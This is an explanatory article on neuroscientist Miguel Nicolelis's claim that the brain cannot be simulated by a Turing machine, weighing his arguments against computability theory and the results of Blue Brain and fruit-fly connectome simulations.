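# Miguel Nicolelis's critique of whole-brain simulation and the Human Brain Project

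## What Nicolelis has said about simulating the brain, 2013 to 2026

Miguel Nicolelis, born in São Paulo in 1961, is a Brazilian neuroscientist who has spent most of his career at Duke University in North Carolina. He built his reputation on brain-machine interfaces, devices that read the electrical activity of many brain cells at once and use it to control a robot arm, a wheelchair or a figure on a screen. Since 2013 he has also repeatedly said in public that the brain is not computable and that no machine will ever reproduce it. Several interviewers and commentators have connected these claims with two projects that the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched to simulate brains on supercomputers: Blue Brain and the European Union's Human Brain Project (HBP).

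A whole-brain simulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the activity of an entire brain by simulating its parts. In Markram's version, the parts are neurons (nerve cells) and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. The modellers write equations for each part, connect the parts based on the brain's anatomy, and use a computer to calculate how the whole system behaves over time.

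Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL, *Henry Markram*). Its aim was to build and simulate rodent brain tissue in cellular detail. In 2024 the project released its largest models, which covered two regions of the rat brain, and announced that it would close at the end of the year.

The European Commission picked the HBP as one of its flagship research programmes in January 2013, with Markram as coordinator. The project aimed to construct "a computerized simulation of the human brain", according to the World Economic Forum's *Henry Markram* profile. It ran until 2023 and, according to a booklet the project published late in its run, involved more than 500 researchers in 19 countries.

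A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a finite list of rules. It is the standard model of a step-by-step procedure, and with enough tape and time it can work out anything that a digital computer can. Something is computable if a Turing machine can work it out, to any precision asked for, in a finite number of steps. Pi is computable, although its digits never end. Turing also proved that no such procedure can answer some clearly defined questions. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Calling the brain "not computable" therefore means that no digital computer could work out everything it does, however powerful the computer, which is a much stronger claim than saying the brain is too big for present computers.

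### Where the doubts came from

Nicolelis was sceptical of explaining brains one cell at a time long before he spoke publicly about simulating them. He trained as a doctor at the University of São Paulo and then wrote a doctoral thesis, half of which was a computing project on neural connections. He told the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP (2005) that the thesis convinced him neuroscientists had to stop looking at single neurons and record many together. About 40 laboratories turned him down, but John Chapin, at Hahnemann University in Philadelphia, had the same idea and took him on.

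In 1991 the two men recorded 26 neurons at once in a rat. After moving to Duke, Nicolelis published a paper in *Science* in 1995 that followed a touch signal in the rat from the first sensory nerve cells to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that he could not predict what the whole circuit would do from recordings at any single place, because every structure along the path carried information from the others.

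The brain-machine interface began as a way to win this argument. In a filmed interview for The Mind of the Universe, Nicolelis recalled that by 1997 he and Chapin had published many papers without persuading enough of their colleagues, and wanted a demonstration that nobody could ignore. They linked animals' brains to a device, which the animals could move using a population of neurons working together but not using a single neuron. The experiments started with rats, followed by monkeys and then patients undergoing surgery for Parkinson's disease. In 2014 Juliano Pinto, a paraplegic man wearing a robotic suit controlled by his brain activity, took a ceremonial kick at the opening of the football World Cup in Brazil.

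Few people have more experience than Nicolelis in studying what groups of neurons do in a living, moving animal. This gives him unusual authority on that subject, but less on whether a Turing machine could reproduce what the neurons do. That is partly a question for mathematicians and physicists, and recording neurons does not settle it.

He also had a connection with Lausanne, though not with Blue Brain, judging by his own account. In the 2005 interview he said people in Switzerland had offered to help him raise US$6 million for a neuroscience institute he was founding in Natal, in north-eastern Brazil, if he also created one in Lausanne as the centre of an international network. He accepted. The network was his own idea, modelled on Germany's Max Planck Institutes.

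### The record from 2013

Nicolelis's position became widely known through a statement he made in Boston in February 2013, during the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Antonio Regalado's *The Brain Is Not Computable* (2013), an article in *MIT Technology Review*, quoted him: "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." Nicolelis argued that the brain's most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. In nonlinear interactions, effects do not simply add up or grow in proportion to their causes. He compared the brain to the stock market, which nobody can compute in advance.

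His target that day was Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whom Google had recently hired as a director of engineering. Kurzweil expects a "Singularity", when machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence, and believes people will be able to copy their minds into computers. Nicolelis called the Singularity "a bunch of hot air" and said of copying minds, "Downloads will never happen." The article doesn't mention the HBP, Blue Brain or Markram, so it gives no support for reading his remarks as a verdict on the HBP, even though the European Commission had announced its choice of that project only weeks before.

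The article also conflates simulating a brain with creating a consciousness. Nicolelis said that all the computer chips in the world would not create a consciousness. But people might still disagree about whether a computer was conscious even if it reproduced the firing of every neuron in a brain, so his remark is less relevant to whole-brain simulation than the headline is.

Two years later he set out the case in detail in *The Relativistic Brain*, a short monograph that his laboratory announced in May 2015 (Nicolelis Lab, 2015). Its subtitle promises to explain how the brain works "and why it cannot be simulated by a Turing machine". His co-author was Ronald Cicurel, a mathematician and philosopher living in Switzerland whom Nicolelis describes as a good friend, and with whom he worked out many of his ideas on walks in Montreux. Cicurel works on mathematical logic and the philosophy of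 science, and was a fellow of the institute in Natal. He had already published his own book on the theme, which Pacífico and Dantas (2023) call *The Computer Will Not Digest The Brain* in their review of the monograph.

Nicolelis Lab's summary of the monograph is as categorical as the Boston remarks: the authors "refute the possibility that any Turing machine will ever succeed in such a simulation". It also introduces their Relativistic Brain Theory, according to which brains combine the digital spikes of neurons with analog electromagnetic fields that no Turing machine can reproduce. According to Pacífico and Dantas, the authors were denying only that computers or artificial intelligence could reproduce the full complexity of an animal brain, and did not mean to belittle them as engines of human progress.

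The book led to a round of interviews, in which the HBP first appears in the record. Kathleen Miles interviewed Nicolelis in 2015 for *The WorldPost*, in a piece now on the site of *Noema Magazine*. His main argument was about evolution. He said that computer scientists and some bioengineers suppose the brain follows a blueprint, but that it arose from a huge sequence of random events that will never happen again, and that it can't be reverse-engineered because nobody built it. He also said that the brain "is not amenable to a description by an algorithm", meaning a procedure of the kind a Turing machine follows. He added that people misuse the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following a definite procedure. In his view, Church and Turing never meant it to apply to the natural world.

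Miles objected that the internet and the stock market are unpredictable too, yet people know how to make them and could start them again after a crash. Nicolelis agreed that one can create a Google, but replied that one still cannot predict what he will search for tomorrow. That is true, but it only rules out forecasting what one person will do on a given day. Someone who simulates a brain might just want a system that behaves as brains do, which his reply does not rule out.

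He also told Miles that a computer writing text would produce no metaphors, double meanings or irony. Language models now produce all three, which is evidence against his view of what machines can do. It isn't evidence against his view of what they can simulate, because nobody built those models by copying a brain cell by cell.

Miles writes that Nicolelis "focuses his criticism" on the HBP, which she describes as Markram's brainchild, but none of the answers she prints mentions the project or Markram. The other evidence from this period is also second-hand. Danaylov (2015), in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, introduces a 90-minute episode of the podcast Singularity.FM and lists Blue Brain and "the collapse of the Human Brain Project" among its topics. It is unclear from the list whether "collapse" was a guest's word or the host's, and it was premature in May 2015, when the project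 still had eight years to run. A blog post, *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), summarises a video discussion between the two men and reports their scepticism about the "more grandiose aims" of both the HBP and the BRAIN Initiative, the American research programme launched by President Obama.

It is fairly safe to say that Nicolelis criticised the HBP, because three separate accounts indicate it. They do not show what he said, and neither they nor the interviews he gave before and after contain a direct quotation from him about Markram, Blue Brain or the HBP. Anyone who attributes a specific criticism of Markram's projects to him is extrapolating from what he says about brains and computers in general.

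Nicolelis's fullest statement in his own words is his interview for The Mind of the Universe, from about the start of 2016. Asked whether digital machines can emulate human behaviour, he answered: "No, not a chance, not ever, never, actually." He said that brains do not run on algorithms or binary logic and do not separate software from hardware, and that important components of the mind are analog, meaning they vary continuously rather than in steps. Digital processes, he said, "can approximate, but they cannot emulate" analog ones. This concedes more than he seems to have intended, because a simulation of any physical system is an approximation, and the people who build one want to know whether it is good enough.

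He does not object to all models. In the same interview he said that he was building analog models of the brain to study how its magnetic fields interact with its neurons. He also criticised the American BRAIN Initiative. He said it was doing what he and Chapin had started, recording ever more neurons in working circuits, but that it emphasised technology when it should have emphasised questions. In this interview, as in *The WorldPost*, he said his main worry was that people who are constantly exposed to computers will come to behave like them.

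After 2016, Nicolelis restated the same position in new contexts. The title of Nicolelis (2018), a chapter in a collection of essays by forty neuroscientists, states that the human brain "cannot be simulated by any turing machine". Nicolelis (2020), in *The true creator of everything*, made this view part of a much broader theory, in which the human brain is at the centre of the only universe people can know. The table of contents of Penguin Livros' *O Verdadeiro Criador de Tudo* (2024), the edition published in Portugal, lists one chapter on the Relativistic Brain Theory and another on why the "true creator", the brain, is not a Turing machine. By July 2023, Nicolelis was also discussing ChatGPT. Teixeira (2023), in *IA não é inteligência e sim marketing para explorar trabalho humano*, an interview for the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, reports Nicolelis's view that intelligence results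 from millions of years of evolution, which binary code cannot compute.

His latest statements date from 2026, after both of Markram's projects had ended. In Terra's interview *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), published on 17 August, he said the founders of cybernetics in the 1940s took the human brain as their inspiration and thought it possible to reproduce the brain, and later the mind, in digital systems. He called this "the great illusion that remains alive 80 years later" (translated from Portuguese). On 1 September he told an audience in São Paulo that the brain is not a computer, "never was and never will be", according to Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026). He argued that the brain works with organic matter and that everything it comes into contact with alters its microscopic structure.

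Taken literally, this contradicts his earlier statements. In 2016 he accepted an interviewer's description of the brain as "an organic computer", and the publisher's description of his 2020 book uses the same phrase. By "computer" in 2026 he probably meant a digital computer, in which case he has not changed his mind. In thirteen years he has never suggested that a faster machine or a better model might change his answer.

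### Impossibility and method

Nicolelis makes two different claims in these statements. The first, the impossibility claim, is that no digital computer, however powerful, could ever simulate a brain. He stated it most precisely in the 2016 interview, when he said that the brain computes with organic tissue and that "that kind of computation is not reducible to an algorithm".

The second claim, the method claim, is that studying or modelling molecules and synapses will not explain how the whole brain works. Nicolelis made it late in the same interview, while discussing colleagues who want to go deeper into the brain's molecular structure. He found this fine as an intellectual pursuit, but did not think any of it "will allow us to explain how the system works". He said the system is so nonlinear that nobody who starts from a molecule can trace a path back up to the whole. He had drawn this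 lesson from the 1995 rat recordings, and it does not rely on Turing.

Either claim could be true without the other. A digital computer might simulate a brain in every detail, yet its builders might understand neither the brain nor the simulation. It is also possible that brains contain some process no Turing machine can reproduce, but that studying synapses could still explain most of what brains do.

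The claims also have to be tested differently. A digital simulation that reproduced the activity of an animal's whole brain would refute the impossibility claim, at least for that animal. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence for the claim, since a project can also fail because it lacks data, computing power or competent management. Researchers can find evidence for or against the method claim by checking whether detailed models have explained anything that recordings of whole circuits had not.

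Nicolelis's claim about method concerned scientists who study a molecule or a synapse by itself. Applying it to simulation requires a further argument, which he did not spell out. Markram's modellers combine millions of such parts and compute how they interact. They could answer that they use a supercomputer because nobody can work out nonlinear interactions on that scale by hand.

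## The theoretical argument that a brain cannot be computed

To show that a brain cannot be computed, Nicolelis has to identify something that matters to what brains do and that no Turing machine could compute, even approximately, however long it ran. Showing that brains are complicated, analog or hard to predict is not enough. He and Cicurel offer several candidates in *The Relativistic Brain* and in interviews. Cicurel may have known the opposing case firsthand, since Pacífico and Dantas describe him as one of the founders of Blue Brain.

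### Spikes and fields

Relativistic Brain Theory divides the brain's activity into a digital part and an analog part. The digital part consists of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that a neuron either sends or doesn't. The analog part consists of electromagnetic fields, which electrical activity creates and which vary smoothly in strength from place to place.

According to the blog post *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind*, which summarises the book, the two parts form a loop. Activity in neurons and in the white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions, creates small fields. The bundles work as a "biological coil", much like the wire in an electromagnet. These fields add up across the brain, and the combined field changes how the neurons fire, which changes the field again. Nicolelis and Cicurel assign pain, sight, dreaming and consciousness to the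 analog side.

The fields certainly exist, because EEG and MEG scanners detect them from outside the head, but it is harder to say whether they have much effect. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden, who has a closely related theory of consciousness, treats it as confirmed in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020) that external fields can influence the firing of neurons. But one of his examples is the coils that doctors use for magnetic brain stimulation, which produce fields of about one tesla. According to the title of the chapter on Nicolelis's theory in the Penguin Livros edition of his 2020 book, everything comes down to one picotesla, a trillion times weaker.

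Even if the fields matter as much as the theory requires, the argument also depends on Nicolelis and Cicurel's claim that no program can capture how the fields arise or what they do. According to the blog post's summary, their reason is that information in the brain is part of the tissue, so nobody can extract it and run it elsewhere.

However, a simulation does not have to extract anything. Engineers routinely calculate continuous fields on digital computers by dividing space into small cells and time into short steps, then working out the field in each cell at each step from the currents and the neighbouring cells. The answer is slightly wrong, but they can make the error as small as they like by using smaller cells and shorter steps, which is all that "computable" requires. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* (2023) states the general rule that a Turing machine can simulate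 every physical system whose defining equations are known. *Putting reins on the brain* (2014) calls the neuron itself an analog machine, because even the slightest input moves it closer to or further from firing, so being analog does not set the fields apart from the rest of the brain.

Random noise also limits how much precision a brain can use. Ion channels, the pores that let charge through a neuron's membrane, open and close at random, and synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal. Suppose, in round numbers, that a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and fluctuates at random by 0.1 millivolts. Then only about the first three digits of that voltage could reliably affect other neurons, while an ordinary computer works with about 16 digits.

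Nicolelis is still right that digital processes only approximate analog ones, but this limit applies to a pendulum as much as to a brain. The physicist David Deutsch made the same point about every continuous system in classical physics, as the philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir (2019) explain in *The Church-Turing Thesis*. No Turing machine can simulate such a system perfectly, because it involves real numbers whose endless digits no procedure can generate.

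Nicolelis has better arguments available. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the standard three-dimensional wave equation can start from a computable state and develop in a way that no Turing machine can calculate. Electromagnetic waves in empty space obey the same equation, so this is probably the best mathematical support for uncomputable fields. But Copeland and Shagrir note that nobody knows whether the starting state is physically possible. The brain is also an unlikely place to find it, because the brain's fields fluctuate so slowly that the corresponding waves are far longer than a head. Modellers can therefore usually ignore wave motion and compute the field directly from the currents at each moment.

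Another possible source of uncomputable behavior is the threshold at which a neuron fires. Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation* includes the result that no Turing machine can decide, for every pair of computable numbers, whether the two are equal. A machine that compares two equal numbers digit by digit will never find a difference, but it can never rule out one in the digits it hasn't checked. A neuron with a perfectly sharp threshold would in effect have to settle such questions. Real neurons are too noisy for that, so when the voltage is extremely close to the threshold, the neuron might or might not fire.

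Danaylov mentions 23 predictions that the authors offer as ways to falsify their theory, and the blog post describes two of them. One is that the white-matter coils do not function during deep sleep, coma or anaesthesia. Finding the coils working normally in an unconscious patient would count against the theory. Evidence that they stop working would be less informative, because firing patterns also change when people lose consciousness, and this would change the fields whether or not the fields had any effect. The other prediction is that more complex brains need more white matter, which almost anyone would expect, because bigger networks need more wiring.

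McFadden proposes a sharper test. He predicts that suitably shaped radio or microwave fields would strengthen or suppress the movement a person makes in response to a stimulus, depending on the fields' frequency and phase. The test would at least help show whether fields influence behaviour.

No experiment, including this one, would show on its own that they are non-computable, because a program can be written to reproduce any finite set of measurements, if only by storing them in a list. Evidence of non-computability would have to come from a well-confirmed physical theory whose equations no Turing machine could solve, even approximately.

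The theory would also allow for other kinds of machine. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025), a paper based on McFadden's theory, presents computing with fields as a route to conscious AI. Nicolelis would therefore need a further argument for his statement that "no engineering" can reproduce the brain, even if he were right about digital computers.

### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

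Nicolelis is right that people misapply the Church-Turing thesis to nature. Copeland makes the same complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. The thesis is about what logicians call effective methods, which are finite lists of exact instructions that a person could follow with paper and pencil, without any insight, to produce the result in a finite number of steps. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did such work. Copeland points out that Turing did not prove that his machine can compute whatever any computer of any design can compute, although well-known philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, have credited him with doing so. Some philosophers think Copeland reads the thesis too narrowly, but his reading helps Nicolelis most.

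This point helps Nicolelis only a little. It rebuts the argument that a computer can simulate a brain because Church and Turing proved it, but a computer may still be able to do so. In 1985, Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently put forward a claim that does apply to brains, that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir consider an even stronger claim, that a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of any system's behaviour. They say that it would be premature to call this true, but that there is "not a shred of evidence" that it is false in the actual universe.

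In an appendix to their book, Nicolelis and Cicurel use the word "hypercomputer" for a brain that could do more than any Turing machine. Copeland thinks nothing known rules out such a brain. One of his examples of a hypercomputer is a machine that performs its first step in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps in two moments, so it can report whether any ordinary program ever stops. Another stores a number with infinitely many digits on a single square of its tape. Neurons take around a millisecond to fire and their signals are noisy, so it is hard to see how they could do either.

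### Unpredictable and non-computable

Nicolelis often compares the brain with the weather and the stock market. He told Miles that non-computable functions are "things that cannot be solved analytically". He thus conflates three different properties: having no formula, being impossible to forecast, and being non-computable.

Solving a problem analytically means finding a formula that gives the answer directly. Mathematicians have no usable general formula for the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects, such as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, move under one another's gravity. Space agencies still calculate such paths by working out the forces, moving each simulated object a short distance, and repeating.

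A system can also have a formula and still defeat forecasters. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1−x), do the same to the result, and keep going. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225. Each step is trivial, and there is even an exact formula for the value after n steps, sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x), where x is the starting value. But the gap between two nearly identical starting values roughly doubles with each step, which means that it grows about a thousandfold every ten steps:

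| Steps | Approximate error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 | 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 30 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 | 10⁻³ |
| 50 | 1 |

After about 50 steps the error is as large as the whole range of x, and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps. The weather is hard to forecast for the same reason.

Yet the sequence is computable. If the starting value is exactly 0.3, a laptop can find the thousandth term to any precision by carrying about 300 extra digits. Weather forecasters do not know the exact starting state, and even a hypercomputer could not supply it.

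The halting problem is a different kind of obstacle because it remains even when no data is missing. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program, whether it would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, despite having D's complete text, so no such program H can exist. Nicolelis has given no comparable proof for brains.

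Even a proof of that sort might not rule out a simulation. A computer can run any program step by step, although no general method exists for predicting whether the run will end. Copeland and Shagrir point out that, similarly, a Turing machine may be able to simulate a physical process to any accuracy even though some questions about its entire future, such as whether a planetary system is stable, have no computable answer in general.

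Church showed that an endless random sequence is uncomputable, so if ion channels are truly random, no Turing machine can be relied on to reproduce the exact order in which they open. A series of coin tosses is uncomputable in the same sense. A Turing machine can still generate numbers with practically the same statistics as the channel openings.

Forecasting one particular brain second by second is probably impossible, but simulating a typical brain does not require it, just as a climate model can produce realistic winters without predicting the weather on a given day. A perfect biological duplicate of Nicolelis would still have a brain, even though it would soon start searching for different things online than he does, because the noise in the two brains would differ.

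A commenter on Elwes's *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis* (2012) guessed that many small random fluctuations in the brain grow large enough to notice, and said it was up to the modeller whether to treat them as essential. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2014) makes the related point that a simulation reproduces only the relevant aspects of a thing, and nobody knows which aspects are relevant to consciousness. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose think that the brain's physical properties are essential. If they are right, a simulation that reproduced all the behaviour might still not be conscious, though it would still count as a simulation.

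### Evolution and copying

Nicolelis's evolutionary argument draws on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined replaying the tape of life and getting a different result each time. Nicolelis concludes that no laboratory or machine can simulate the process that produced brains. In his 2020 book he adds that evolution on another planet would have given Mr Spock, the alien in *Star Trek*, a completely different brain from ours, so he would describe the universe differently.

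Even if all of this is true, it only shows that nobody is likely to arrive at a human brain by starting evolution again. Copying something does not require repeating its history. Every pregnancy produces a new human brain in nine months. In 2010 Craig Venter's team synthesised a bacterium's genome, about a million letters long, from a sequence stored on a computer, and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell then lived and divided. The team needed an existing cell, but it did not need to know how evolution had arrived at the sequence. The fact that nobody built the brain is not an obstacle either, because people use reverse engineering to understand things they did not build.

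The lack of a blueprint does cause a practical problem, because nobody knows in advance which details of a brain a simulation can leave out. Someone copying a radio can guess which parts matter, since a designer put them there for a reason, but brain modellers may have to measure an enormous number of details.

In a related argument, Nicolelis told The Mind of the Universe that nothing a biological system creates can be more complex than the system itself. But a simulated brain would not have to be more complex than a real one. Evolution is also awkward for this claim, since it produced human brains from much simpler ancestors.

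### A brain that rewires itself

In 1983 Jon Kaas and Michael Merzenich reported that the adult brain reorganises itself after an injury elsewhere in the body. Nicolelis regards this adaptability, called plasticity, as the central fact about brains, and he argues that it rules out a digital machine that needs code to run. A brain has no separate software and hardware because its activity changes its tissue, which in turn changes its activity. He told Miles that a computer always gives the same answer in the same situation.

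A program can change its own parameters as it runs, so its response to the same input can change. In an artificial neural network, each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A simple learning rule might add 0.1 to the weight whenever both units are active together. After this happens twice, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.7, and the second unit responds more strongly to the same input. A simulated brain can learn in the same way, because the program stores the strength of each synapse as a number that it can update, and it can also add or delete synapses.

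Nicolelis could answer that a brain's learning rules themselves change, but a computer keeps its program in memory and can rewrite it too. Computability also does not depend on keeping software and hardware separate. Copeland describes two ways to program a Turing machine: someone can write the instructions on the tape or wire them into the head that reads it. The wired machine has no separate software, but a universal Turing machine, which takes its instructions from the tape, can reproduce everything the wired machine does. Simulating plasticity requires only that the changes follow rules of some kind, which may include chance, and that neuroscientists can discover those rules, though they do not yet know all of them.

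### Gödel and mathematical intuition

The last argument concerns meaning. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information measures how much uncertainty a message removes. If the possible messages have probabilities p, the average information is −Σ p log₂ p bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a choice among four equally likely messages carries two, whatever the messages mean. Nicolelis and Cicurel contrast this with "Gödelian" information, which carries meaning. They say brains handle both kinds, while Turing machines handle only Shannon's.

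Other writers share part of this view. In *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, Romain Brette argues that neural activity could carry Shannon information about the world only if some final stage in the brain interpreted it in objective terms, like an inner observer watching a screen. *The computational power of the human brain* (2023) contrasts a Turing machine's fixed steps with the human ability to judge whether a statement is true, which involves its meaning. These are reasonable objections to a way of describing brains, but they don't show that a computer could not reproduce the physical events in a brain, from which Nicolelis himself thinks the mind emerges.

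Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He showed how to construct, for any such system F, a sentence G that means, in effect, "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician cannot be F or any other machine. Penrose later developed the argument at length. Nicolelis gives a shorter version. He says that Gödel showed that mathematicians need intuition, and that a computer will never have it.

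The usual objection is that Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Nobody could know this about a system as complicated as a human brain, and human reasoning may well be inconsistent. People could also be machines that don't know their own program, and so could not write down their own G. Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously than Lucas, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could solve.

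Penrose also saw that he needed a non-computable physical process. He did not think known physics contained a suitable one, so he looked for it in a future theory of quantum gravity. Nicolelis and Cicurel rely on electromagnetic fields. These are much easier to study, but their known equations give little reason to expect anything non-computable in a brain.

Syropoulos (2009), in *Can we debug the Universe?*, makes a similar argument from particular theorems. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, which Syropoulos says no Turing machine could settle because it would have to check infinitely many numbers. He expected a human to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as well. But a machine can search through proofs instead of numbers. Turing showed that his universal machine can prove every provable formula of first-order logic, the standard language of formal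 mathematics. A formal version of Wiles's proof is finite, so a machine that tried every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach it without any intuition, though this might take billions of years.

AI systems have since found much faster methods. They solved several major open problems in 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI that November. These results count against Nicolelis's claim that mathematics needs an intuition computers lack. Like language models, they are not evidence against his claim about simulating brains.

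## What brain simulations have achieved

The theoretical arguments do not settle whether a computer could simulate a brain, so this section looks at what existing simulations can do. Most of them work in roughly the same way. Researchers study brain tissue to find the neurons' shapes and which ones connect. They give each neuron equations for its voltage, which depends on the signals arriving at its synapses and the charge leaking through its membrane. A computer calculates how much every voltage changes in a fraction of a millisecond, updates them all, and repeats. The researchers then compare the results with recordings from animals.

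The simplest common version treats a whole neuron as a single point. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it to model a fruit fly's brain, with two equations for each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is the input it is receiving, and t is time in milliseconds. With no input, v settles at −52. Each time a neuron that connects to it fires, g rises by 0.275 for every synapse between the two. If the neuron that fired is inhibitory, meaning it quiets the neurons it connects to, g falls by that amount instead. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. Suppose one neuron connects to another through 100 synapses. A single spike from the first raises the second's voltage by about 4.3 millivolts, which is too little to make it fire, but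 two spikes 5 milliseconds apart are enough.

### Blue Brain's piece of rat cortex

Blue Brain used much more elaborate neuron models. Its modellers divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels that open and close as the voltage changes.

The project's best-known result, published in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram et al., 2015), is a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. The model contains about 31,000 neurons of 207 kinds, with about 37 million synapses between them.

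The modellers had to infer most of the wiring, because nobody had mapped it. They placed digital neurons in the volume and looked for where the branches of two cells overlapped. They then limited the number of synapses to match measurements from real tissue. According to Neuroscience News' *Building a Digital Piece of Brain*, the simulations reproduced the results of a range of experiments on brain slices and living animals without any tuning. The team also found that the network switched sharply between firing in step and firing out of step.

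Critics complained that the model revealed little new, which seems mostly fair. Reproducing known experiments is a good test of a model, but it isn't a discovery. The sharp switch is interesting only if it also happens in rats' brains.

A few years earlier, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung had raised a deeper problem with Markram's Blue Brain project in a book excerpted in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Seung thought the project had a potentially fatal flaw because it lacked a well-defined criterion of success. In 2009 Markram had accused a rival at IBM, Dharmendra Modha, of deceiving the public by announcing a simulation of a cat's brain. Seung replied that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim the result is like a brain, and asked how people could know that Markram's own project was any better. He also doubted Blue Brain's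 wiring, because researchers had already found that real neurons don't simply connect at random wherever they touch.

Markram in effect answered with the 2015 paper, which tested whether the model reproduced experiments without being tuned to fit them. This standard is reasonable but easier to meet than it sounds. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) points out that different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity, so a match does not show that the model has the right mechanism. The report also cites the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who objected that Blue Brain's wiring was realistic only in a statistical sense.

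The project's last model of the somatosensory cortex, released in 2024, was about 135 times larger, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team recreated five laboratory experiments in it, but had used two of them to calibrate it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some of the tests relied on responses to whisker movements, although the model represents an area outside the whisker region.

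Blue Brain closed at the end of that year. It left its simulation software and a sample of the model for anyone to use, and a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, continues to provide its models. Blue Brain's reconstructions were blocks of tissue without a body, so they could match recordings of neurons but had little chance of explaining a rat's behaviour.

### A fly brain built from its wiring

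Modellers of the fruit fly have a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, which Blue Brain lacked. Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same properties, set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used each neuron's predicted chemical messenger to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They adjusted only one number, the 0.275 in the rule above, using what was already known about how flies respond to sugar.

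The team turned on simulated taste neurons to see which others fired. They then checked the results in living flies using optogenetics, a technique that switches genetically altered neurons on or off with light. Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91% were correct.

That figure is somewhat flattering. In the largest test, the team stimulated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Most types had no effect:

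| | Proboscis extended | Did not extend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

Always predicting that the proboscis would not move would have been right 87% of the time. More impressively, 10 of the 11 types the model picked out did make it move, and the model missed only four others that did. Excluding this test, the model's overall accuracy was 84%.

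The details of the wiring mattered. With the real connections, stimulating the sugar neurons always activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 simulations.

The model also led to a discovery about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e. Researchers had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, they suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong, and living flies turned out to respond the same way.

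The model covers nearly the whole brain, but the team tested it only on feeding and grooming. Even the strongest sugar signal activated 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the total. The simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so the model does badly on circuits in which one neuron quiets another that is already active. It also leaves out neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act well beyond a single synapse. The model was wrong about a cell type called Usnea, which probably depends on neuropeptides. Blocking neuropeptide processing in those cells had the same effect on the flies as silencing the cells completely.

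A newer model explains part of how flies walk. Many animals can walk without input from the brain, so biologists have long assumed that a circuit in the spinal cord, or the nerve cord in insects, generates the rhythm. They had struggled to pinpoint this circuit in any animal, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026). Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit by simulating the fly's nerve cord from its connectome, in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*. In the simulation, they stimulated the neurons that carry commands from the brain, one at a time. Most produced no rhythm, and the strongest rhythm came from a neuron that other researchers had already linked to walking forward.

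The team then deleted neurons from the simulation until the rhythm stopped, which showed that three neurons were enough to produce it. Two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron form a loop. This was surprising because such rhythms are traditionally thought to come from groups of neurons that take turns inhibiting each other. John Tuthill, one of the team's leaders, told The Transmitter that it was the only time in his career that modelling had guided the research to this extent.

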